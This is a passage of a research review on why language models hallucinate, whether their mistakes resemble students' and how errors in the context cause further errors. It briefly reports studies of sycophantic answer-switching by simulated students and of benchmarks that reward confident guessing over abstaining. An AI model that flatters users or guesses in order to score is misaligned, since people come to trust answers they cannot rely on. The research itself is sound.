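The human continuations were far less predictable than those from greedy decoding or beam search. Each repeat of a phrase also made the next one more likely. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoided this repetition but produced text that was less predictable than human writing. Samples from a perfect predictor would have been as predictable as human writing on average, so the extra unpredictability reflects the small amounts of probability that GPT-2 wrongly gave to a very large number of unlikely tokens.

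Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, removes those tokens. It samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the earlier example, where the right answer has a probability of 70%, a misconception 25% and garble 5%, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 removes the garble and leaves the right answer at 74% and the misconception at 26%. If the garble takes many different forms, a temperature of 0.5 would also remove nearly all of it, but would raise the right answer to 89%. Nucleus sampling therefore preserves more of the variety in human answers, including common mistakes.

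Newer models can still get stuck repeating themselves. For its R1 model, released in 2025, DeepSeek recommends temperatures between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. Alibaba warns against greedy decoding for its Qwen3 models, released the same year, for the same reason.

Model output can also lack variety, as in the one-word answers that *The One-Word Census* collected. Temperature may not be the main cause, because chat training can also concentrate probability on a few answers. A chat model may give much the same reply each time even at a temperature of 1.

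### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

A model can also produce falsehoods that nobody wrote. Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated model will hallucinate even if everything in its training text is true.

The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a training set contains a million statements of such facts, and 20% of them appear only once. If we took out one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the set didn't contain it. So about 20% of further statements from the same source should be new. This is called the Good–Turing estimate of how much is missing from a sample.

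A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The model may correctly reproduce the facts that appeared once, but their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the training text.

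In the simplest version of the result, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Here M is the share of the n training statements that appear exactly once, and C is the model's calibration error. If n is a million, M is 20%, and there are a million false statements for every true one, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 19.3% of its statements. A model that only repeated its training statements would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated, and its loss on new text would be infinite.

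A model is calibrated in this sense if, among all whole statements to which it gives a certain probability, the average frequency in the source equals that probability. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have evidence that base models are well calibrated, but on single tokens rather than whole statements. Kalai and Vempala point out that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated on tokens, yet mostly produced gibberish.

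The proof makes four main assumptions. Each document contains at most one of these facts, the training text contains no false ones, and false statements greatly outnumber true ones. The fourth assumption, called regularity, is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A weaker version requires only that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than average. The documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change, and the model writes without a prompt.

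The result doesn't apply to every kind of mistake. Arithmetic follows learnable rules, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get unseen sums wrong. The result also doesn't apply to facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala give the example of published article titles, which usually appear in several places. When models invent such titles, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

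### Questions and the option of not answering

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to models that answer questions and can reply that they don't know. It showed that a model that avoids errors when writing could also be used to tell valid statements from errors, so writing without errors is at least as hard as telling the two apart.

To turn a language model into a classifier, they call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The test is an even mix of valid statements from the training source and errors drawn at random. Without prompts, the result is

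error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. The proof has two parts. Every error that the classifier wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/E, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates those errors at least 10% of the time. Now suppose the classifier wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the source text. If the model is calibrated, it gives about 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of this, since each has a probability of no more than 1/E, and the rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the formula. The factor of 2 is there because valid statements and errors each make up only half of the test.

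Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose statements above the threshold make up 70% of the source text, but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Scaling up the probabilities of all these statements would lower the loss, so training pushes the model in that direction. Reinforcement learning can undo this calibration. GPT-4's base model assigned probabilities that closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

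For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the theory gives much the same result as before. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues add that errors in the training text would probably raise the error rate.

But they reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A system could look up the answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor predictor of text.

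Lowering the temperature of a base model is no substitute for this, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose someone's birthday is missing from a model's training data, and the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10%, with the other 90% spread evenly over 365 dates. If each complete answer were a single token, "I don't know" would be by far the most likely answer, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise its probability to 82%. But a model often writes something like "She was born on" before the date. At the first token, the probability of starting this way is 90%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 99%. The model then has to give a date, which will almost certainly be wrong.

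Later training could teach models to abstain, but common tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. The same team repeated this criticism in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

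"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one, and abstaining scores zero. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would lose a point on average, so a model less than 90% confident does better to abstain.

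### Tests of the theory and objections to it

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between hallucination and facts seen only once in training. They trained simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the share of facts seen once because calibration got worse at the same time.

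They then deliberately made calibration worse by repeating some of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about them. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. Like a low temperature, this reduces errors but makes the model match the source less faithfully. Developers usually remove repeated text from training data, and Miao and Kearns argue that their result is a reason to make exceptions.

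Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that bad calibration helps only if it stops the model from generating new statements. Suppose there are U unseen statements, all equally likely to be true, and at most K of them are true. Each then has at most a K/U chance of being true, which is tiny. So a model that gives any probability to new statements almost certainly gives some to false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. The database system above avoids this because it never generates new statements.

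Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, whether or not it is true. If that source is Wikipedia, the framework treats Wikipedia's mistakes as facts and true statements that never appear there as hallucinations.

The regularity assumption is the easiest to dispute. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that it leaves a model almost no chance of saying anything both new and true. In science, at least, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The model's expected ratio of true to false statements within this frontier is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). On average, the model produces one falsehood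 for each discovery if every frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, and nine if the chance is 10%.

On this account, a high share of facts seen only once allows for more discoveries as well as more hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, and tested the models on materials that entered a public database after the training data ended. The models found more of these new materials as the share rose. This was also true when the researchers kept the number of different combinations fixed, so the variety of the training data can't explain the whole effect.

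On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, the model produced more correct and more false formulas as the share of combinations that appeared only once in training rose. Training on the examples three or five times made calibration worse when this share was high, and the number of discoveries then stopped rising with the share. The tests counted a formula as correct only if it exactly matched a recorded material, so some formulas counted as false may have described real materials that nobody had recorded.

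## Whether models make the mistakes that people make

Making humanlike mistakes is different from being able to imitate them on request. A model could fail in ways that no person would and still imitate a confused student well. Falsehoods copied from the training text began as human mistakes, so tasks that require the model to work out the answer reveal more about how the model itself goes wrong.

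### Errors that follow probability

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) started from the task language models are trained to do, next-token prediction (also called autoregression), and tried to predict where the models would fail. Even on tasks with exactly one right answer, they expected accuracy to depend on how common the task is in internet text, how probable the input is, and how probable the correct output is.

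One of the 11 tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use this shift on internet forums to hide spoilers, so it is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, which is no more complex.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of shift-cipher messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The choice of shift mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common online, and fewer than 3% at every other shift. The probability of the input had a weaker effect. When encoding messages, GPT-4 got 21% of probable sentences right and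 11% of improbable ones.

McCoy and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given the input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). Only one message fits a given string of cipher letters, so the first factor should be zero for every other message. But a network's estimate of that factor is noisy and may not be zero for a wrong message. If the wrong message is much more probable as English than the right one, the network can give it a higher probability.

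In one test, GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted" in the phrase "their names were chanted for security reasons". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "changed" is 50 times as probable as "chanted" in that sentence, and the model's reading of the cipher letters favours "chanted" by 19 to 1. The odds are then 50 to 19 for "changed", a probability of 72%. If the model read the letters well enough to favour "chanted" by 999 to 1, the probability of "changed" would drop to 5%. When GPT-4 could hardly read the cipher, it produced famous text instead. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor, written with a shift of 10, as "To be or not to be, that is the question".

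A person who can decode a shift of 13 presumably knows to move every letter back by the same number of places, a procedure that works for any shift and any words. That person might slip on a letter, or read "changed" for "chanted" in a hurry. But McCoy and colleagues infer from how the procedure works that the person wouldn't go from half right to almost always wrong because the shift was 12 instead of 13.

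The researchers tested chat models with simple prompts, but they attribute the failures to pretraining because it is by far the longest phase of training. The smaller models they tried, OLMo and Llama 2, scored 0% on most tasks, so those results couldn't show any trend. The researchers claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, and they accept that better prompting raises accuracy.

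### The same effects in reasoning models

The scores above are out of date, because reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer, do much better on such tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the study with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. But its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

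The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared, but came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1-preview sorted ordinary word lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did substantially better in alphabetical order when every word began with "i". Task frequency also affected the length of the model's hidden working, even where it barely affected accuracy. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens on the second letters.

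Later cipher tests give scattered support. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, correctly decoded at most 36% of whole messages at a shift of 12. In one example with a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded "udnler coptzh" as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo", so the model had replaced a nonsense word with an English one. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that no model did well on every cipher tested, and that all the models made many mistakes with names on two of the harder ciphers. The mistakes with names fit the same account, because the rest of a sentence gives little help in guessing a name.

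Neither study repeats the original comparison on the leading models of 2026, which may no longer show the effect on a task this simple. A model that can run code doesn't need to guess, since a few lines of Python can decode any shift exactly.

### Wrong answers that students also choose

Multiple-choice tests allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can count how many students picked each wrong option. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, each answered by at least 50 students. They gave the questions to Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

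When a model answered wrongly by choosing a letter, it picked the students' most common wrong option between 49% and 59% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. The smallest Qwen model made about four times as many mistakes as the largest (1,781 against 435), but when it was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong option only slightly less often (52% against 59%).

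Students who get a question wrong don't always choose the most common wrong option. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so 46% of the students who answer wrongly choose the most common one. If real questions have a similar split, the models' wrong choices were about as typical as a student's.

Another scoring method weakens that conclusion. Liu and colleagues also showed the models only the question and measured the average log probability per token of each option's full text. With this method, the match with students' most common wrong option fell to between 39% and 44%. They suggest that choosing a letter is closer to what students do, since students compare the options side by side. The text score may also partly reflect how an option is worded.

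Models and students may choose the same wrong option because it is close to the right answer, which makes it attractive with only a partial understanding of the question. The overlap doesn't have to come from students' mistakes in the training text.

Models and people agree only weakly about which questions are hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from medical, English and college admission tests, and compared the ratings with real students' results. The rank correlation averaged 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.41 for mathematics but only 0.13 for medicine. GPT-5 reached 0.34, lower than the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1.

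The researchers also estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right, as if the models were a class of students. These estimates matched the difficulty for students even less well than the models' ratings did, because many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. Models therefore tend to fail on different questions than students do, though when a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, it often chooses the same wrong option as students.

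### Asking for a particular mistake

People who build tutoring software or train teachers want simulated students who make realistic mistakes. One method is to describe a misconception and ask a language model to answer as someone who holds it.

Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, tested whether models can reproduce students' mistakes on school mathematics questions. The wrong options came from expert teachers, many with a note on the misconception behind them. The test used 15% of a collection of 1,857 questions. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the test questions, but when asked to play a student with a given misconception, it chose the matching wrong option only 66.3% of the time. The corresponding figures were 85.0% and 64.1% for GPT-4o, and 74.1% and 40.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

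Their method for improving this, MISTAKE, needs no examples of real students' errors. A question might ask for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27.

1. A model proposes a wrong answer, say 17.
2. It infers a misconception that would lead there, such as "the range is the largest number in the list".
3. It then reads the question again with that misconception and answers as the student would.
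4. If the simulated student also arrives at 17, the example gets extra weight in later training. If the student gives the right answer, the method throws the example out.

Two copies of the model then train on the results, one to simulate students and the other to diagnose them, and the process repeats. The check in the last step removes misconceptions that don't explain the error they are supposed to.

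The check improved simulation modestly, raising Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 40.8% to 44.4%. It helped more when models had to write the wrong options themselves. The share of their options that matched a teacher's rose from 22.6% to 37.1% for the Llama model and from 44.7% to 49.0% for GPT-4.1, which needed no retraining. Since teachers wrote the original wrong options, these figures measure agreement with what experts expect of students.

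Newer models follow a stated misconception much more reliably, at least in programming. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave 13 models 60 questions about what a short Python program would print, covering 30 known misconceptions. For instance, some beginners believe that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and", so they expect an error where Python stops after the first side. Claude Opus 5 answered every question correctly when asked to, and gave the misconception's answer 96.7% of the time when asked to hold it. But half of the questions were true-or-false, and on those any wrong answer matches the misconception.

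Some models often gave the correct answer when they were supposed to follow a misconception. Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model specialised for programming, followed the misconception on 45.0% of questions and answered correctly on 53.3%. A general Qwen3 model of the same size followed it on 86.7%. Yeltekin and Bauer read Qwen3-coder's written reasoning and found that it would start from the misconception and then switch midway to solving the problem. They attribute this to training on large amounts of correct code. Results from the older Qwen2.5 models support this explanation less clearly. At 14 billion parameters, the coding model again followed misconceptions less often than the general one (55.0% versus 61.7%), but at 7 billion it followed them more often (53.4% versus 38.3%).

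Models can also write plausible mistakes without being given a misconception. *LLM-itation is the Sincerest Form of Data* (2024) found that buggy programs written by language models failed much the same tests as students' faulty programs. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models for programs that would run but contained exactly one logical error, and compared them with about 74,000 of students' faulty programs from 37 exercises. Two of the researchers judged 401 programs without knowing their source, and couldn't reliably tell the models' errors from the students'.

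This test is limited because the automatic comparison used the most similar of roughly 2,000 student programs for each exercise, so a model's error scored well if even one student had made a similar one. The models' errors also matched the students' less closely on the exercises that students struggled with most.

### When competence leaks through

All these studies prompted the model to make a mistake. Simulating a student also requires determining when to make one, since even weak students get some questions right and strong students get some wrong.

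Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, use the term "competence leakage" for when a model playing a student substitutes its own ability for the student's. They compared their method with several standard ways of asking a model to play a student, all using Qwen3.5-397B. Some prompts only assigned the role, while others added limits on what the student knows or a profile based on the student's past work. The table shows how many questions the weakest and strongest thirds of real students and their simulated versions answered correctly.

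| Students | Real | Role-play prompts | HACHIMI-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade mathematics, weakest third | 74% | 49–50% | 74% |
| Third-grade mathematics, strongest third | 93% | 49–50% | 92% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics, weakest third | 34% | 47–59% | 42% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics, strongest third | 81% | 58–60% | 75% |
| Brazilian science exam, weakest third | 22% | 78–83% | 15% |
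| Brazilian science exam, strongest third | 61% | 82–83% | 68% |

The role-playing model did far too well on the science exam to imitate the weakest students, but on third-grade mathematics it did worse than even the weakest real pupils. It seems to have played one generic student whose level depended on the test and hardly at all on which student it was asked to play, so "leakage" doesn't quite describe the whole problem.

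Jiang and colleagues found the same thing in tutoring conversations. They used two sets of real transcripts, with about 18,000 student turns in total, and had each method write the student's next turn from the conversation so far. When the real student had made a mathematical error, the role-playing models made none 82–93% of the time. For example, one student expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, but all four role-play methods gave the correct 3n − 12.

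In HACHIMI-II, the model first summarises a student's record, then predicts in the third person what the student can manage on a question and which error, if any, the student will make. Fixed rules turn this prediction into limits on the answer, such as "one concrete error at this step", and the model writes the answer within them. The simulated student made an error on 52% of the turns where the real student made one in one set of transcripts, and on 76% in the other.

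A separate model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the errors were of the same kind, at the same stage of the solution and from the same cause. HACHIMI-II reproduced 31.5% of the real errors in the first set and 56.5% in the second, compared with at most 17.2% and 11.0% for role-play. But the reported scores imply that only about 37% of its errors in the first set and 25% in the second matched one that the students had made.

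A simulated student should also hold on to a mistake for as long as a real one would. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) had seven chat models play a student who had just given a wrong answer. In their feedback, the researchers addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. They reasoned that a student with a real misconception would mostly change to the right answer only in the first case.

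The models usually changed to the right answer whatever the feedback said. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B did so 91% of the time after relevant feedback, 89% after irrelevant feedback and 73% when told only that its answer was wrong. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 94%, 93% and 92%. Some real students would also find a careless slip once they knew there was one, so even an accurate simulation wouldn't show a 100-point gap between relevant and irrelevant feedback. But a simulated student that corrects its answer just as often after feedback on the wrong misconception is solving the problem again.

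### Assistant training or the objective

The next-token objective doesn't by itself explain why capable models fail to act less capable, because a model lowers its loss by predicting a weak student's errors when the context shows that such a student is writing. Chess-GPT, for example, played worse when its internal estimate of the players' skill was low. But a request to act as a weak student is poorer evidence that one is writing than a page of the student's work. Teachers probably write such requests more often than students do, so even an ideal predictor might continue with a teacher's idea of a weak student.

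Jiang and colleagues blame the combination of assistant training and the model's own knowledge. Developers train chat models to be correct and helpful, but role-play requires the models to suppress their knowledge. Predicting a student's error uses that knowledge, because the model needs the right method to predict where the student will deviate from it.

Their own experiments suggest that switching from role-play to prediction isn't enough. When they kept the third-person description of the student but removed the step that predicts the student's state on each question, average accuracy on the science exam rose from 38% to 80%, while the real students averaged 39%. So the model could produce fitting errors, but only after it had predicted the student's state on the question. In a study of exam questions, Li and colleagues likewise found that telling models to act as weak students did little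 to stop them from solving questions they could solve.

Further training can also reduce the problem. Do and colleagues trained models on examples of simulated students who changed their answers only after relevant feedback. This widened the gap between the models' correction rate after relevant feedback and their average rate after the other two kinds by as much as 56 percentage points. Chat models can evidently learn to keep a mistake until they get relevant feedback, which suggests that their usual training does little to encourage this.

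The best way to test the effect of assistant training is to compare a chat model with the base model it came from. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs, though on choices in games instead of students' errors. It gave the models the rules and history of a game and checked how well their probabilities for options such as "accept" and "reject" matched 10,050 human decisions.

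In games with several rounds, such as haggling over a price, the base model predicted people's choices better than the chat model in 213 of 235 comparisons. It was still more accurate by five to one when both models received the same plain text, so the prompt format can't explain the result. The chat models predicted better by about four to one in one-off games, and also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that chat training pushes predictions toward what people ought to do. This makes the predictions more accurate where people mostly follow the textbook solution, but less accurate once people start to retaliate or return favours.

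If students' errors work the same way, chat training should do the most harm where errors depend on a student's history, as in tutoring. Liu and colleagues found that chat models' probabilities generally matched students' wrong choices better than base models' did. Their questions didn't depend on earlier ones, so this doesn't contradict the results from games. The chat models may also have matched better because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions.

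The studies of simulated students can't settle the matter because they used chat models. Even Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Ross and Andreas call their base model, had already been trained as an assistant. A direct test would be to give a base model and its chat version the same transcripts of real students, with no instruction to play a role, and compare the errors in their continuations.

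## How mistakes in the context affect later predictions

A context can contain a model's own mistakes as well as a student's wrong answers, because each token the model generates becomes part of the context for the next. In the spelling example, one misspelled word made another about five times as likely because it was evidence of a careless writer. During training, every token in the context comes from a real document, so a model doesn't learn to treat its own mistakes as weaker evidence than a writer's.

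Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that language models learn to imitate text whether or not it is true, so a model given false text should predict more of it.

### Early tests with false statements

Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions in front of a new one and measured accuracy on tasks with two possible answers. The wrong answers barely affected most of the six models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. These results are weak evidence against the prediction because only one of the six, GPT-J, was a plain next-token predictor of the kind behind chatbots. Even without the wrong answers, GPT-J scored only 56.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

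They also built a probe that can be trained without labeled answers. It finds a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. On UnifiedQA, the probe was right 82.1% of the time without wrong answers in the context and 83.8% with them, so the activations still contained information about the correct answers that the output no longer reflected.

*Early Results*, a blog post, describes a test of GPT-4. Each prompt contained up to 1,024 false sums, such as "6+3=10", followed by an unfinished one. Wrong completions became more common as the number of false sums rose to 32, less common from 32 to 128, and more common again from 128 to 1,024, but never exceeded 38 in 100. With two false sums in the prompt, 8 of the 100 completions were comments such as "This pattern does not follow" instead of numbers.

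The author saw the low ceiling as evidence against the simulator view, since 32 false sums in a row should make another very likely. But the test used a temperature of 0.5, and the false sums were scattered over many values. Suppose GPT-4 gave the right total a probability of 25% and spread the other 75% evenly over the 16 wrong totals that two digits from 1 to 9 can have. At a temperature of 0.5, it would still answer correctly 64% of the time. So GPT-4 may have given wrong answers a much higher probability than the rate at which it wrote them.

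The same author then tested GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 on questions with only two possible answers, such as whether apples are red or blue. The conversation already contained up to ten wrong answers, presented as the model's own. The figures here come from a corrected version of the results, because a bug made the first published ones badly wrong. With seven of the ten sets of instructions, errors stayed rare after one or two wrong answers, then rose by about seven percentage points with each additional wrong answer, to about 70% after ten. When the instructions told the model to be consistent with its earlier answers, it was wrong more than 90% of the time after four wrong answers. Describing the model as more intelligent, with an IQ of up to 1,000, did not significantly change the rise.

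### When a model reads its own mistakes

In a long task, a model's own errors accumulate in the context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task to test whether these errors cause more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

The model gets a list of many five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet even the best of the seven models in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

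An early mistake would make all the later totals wrong, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each addition separately. If the conversation wrongly gives the last total as 50 and the next word is worth 7, 57 counts as correct. Even on this measure, accuracy fell as the task went on.

Accuracy could also fall because the conversation gets longer, since models often do worse when they have more text to search. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history had no errors, so length must have an effect. It fell further when the share of errors rose and the length stayed the same, so the errors must also reduce accuracy.

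Larger models handled long histories much better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they still got worse as the share of errors rose, and the researchers report that this effect, called self-conditioning, increased with size. They suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a context, and a history full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

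Reasoning models were the exception. With their thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history contained only wrong answers or only correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for this: reinforcement learning rewards right answers instead of likely continuations, and the models worked on each turn afresh, without referring to their earlier answers. Models without a thinking mode improved when the researchers deleted older turns from the context, which gives some support to the second explanation. Prompting these models to write out their working did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes. Telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context and contained mistakes of their own.

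Adding up numbers is an artificial task, so the researchers also read records of failed attempts at three more realistic benchmarks, in which models shop online, do household tasks in a text-based world or answer research questions. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but acknowledged that it is often a matter of opinion which steps are mistakes.

### Wrong drafts of the same problem

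Reasoning models are less reliable when the context contains a failed attempt at the problem they are working on. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The eight tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. The wrong solutions were real attempts by strong open models, and the researchers kept only problems that those models solved some of the time.

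Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points compared with a fresh start. The table shows averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
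| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The commercial models lost few points, but the researchers tested them only on mathematics because of the cost. On graduate-level science questions, the four open models in the table lost between 17 and 30 points after one wrong draft and between 26 and 34 after two.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24, to see what the models took from the drafts. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the difference between two attempts can be measured by the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. After reading a wrong draft, models wrote new attempts that were closer to it than the attempts they wrote without a draft. The new attempts kept part of the draft's structure but didn't simply copy it.

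Even when the models were told that the draft was wrong, their accuracy dropped substantially on most tasks, and their new attempts still resembled the draft. In cases where the models had themselves correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models largely recovered and sometimes did better than from a fresh start, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual accuracy. It scored 34% on one set of competition problems, compared with 59% from a fresh start, although the two figures cover different mixes of problems.

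GPT-OSS-20B also got gradually worse when it repeatedly revised its own answers. Taking a majority vote among independent answers improved its accuracy instead.

These results are compatible with the finding that thinking prevents self-conditioning. The thinking models in the running-total task could ignore their earlier answers, but the instructions in this study required them to examine the incorrect drafts.

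### Repeated answers and buggy code

Smaller chat models often repeat a wrong answer that appears as their own earlier in the conversation. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on difficult multiple-choice science questions. They picked one of the wrong options at random and presented it as the model's own answer in several earlier turns. After two such turns, that option made up 45% to 87% of a model's mistakes, depending on the model, and after ten turns it made up 75% to 99%. If mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would make up 33%.

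Accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of wrong turns rose from one to five. A model's accuracy on a question without the wrong turns hardly predicted its accuracy with them.

OpenAI's Codex, introduced in 2021, was more likely to write poor or insecure code when the prompt contained such code, according to two 2022 studies cited in *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). An ideal predictor would do the same, because a file full of bugs probably has a careless author whose next function will have bugs too. A transcript in which a Python interpreter gets a simple calculation wrong is a more extreme case. Working interpreters don't make such mistakes, so someone may have made up the transcript, and a good predictor might therefore assign a higher probability to more wrong results.

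Nam and colleagues tested three newer commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each on 50 programming problems that it had failed on its first attempt. When the previous five turns contained a faulty solution, the models' success rate on new attempts was 36% lower on average than without one. When the user suggested the faulty solution, it was 45% lower. A failed program therefore makes another failure at the same problem more likely, but the experiment didn't test source inference's prediction that a bug in one function leads to an unrelated bug in the next.

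The models also copied programs that worked. The researchers gave them a correct but unusual solution to each of five problems and asked for 50 new solutions to each. After seeing such a solution in five earlier turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program all 50 times for three of the problems. Without the earlier solution, it wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs for those three.

### What the inner layers predict

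A model that repeats a mistake may still have the right answer available internally. Halawi and colleagues examined this in 11 models, eight of them base models. They gave each model up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as sorting news stories by topic, followed by a new item. In the misleading prompts, they swapped the labels consistently, for example by labelling every sports story "business".

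GPT-J's accuracy averaged 65.5% over 14 tasks when the examples in the context had correct labels and 37.4% when the labels were swapped. The model was copying the swap and not just making random errors, because it chose the swapped label more often as examples were added. Random labels also lowered accuracy, by about half as much.

As in the work on reading times, the researchers then took a prediction from each layer. In the early layers, GPT-J was about equally accurate with correct and swapped labels. On nearly all the tasks, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, after which accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. When the researchers removed everything after layer 16, accuracy with swapped labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

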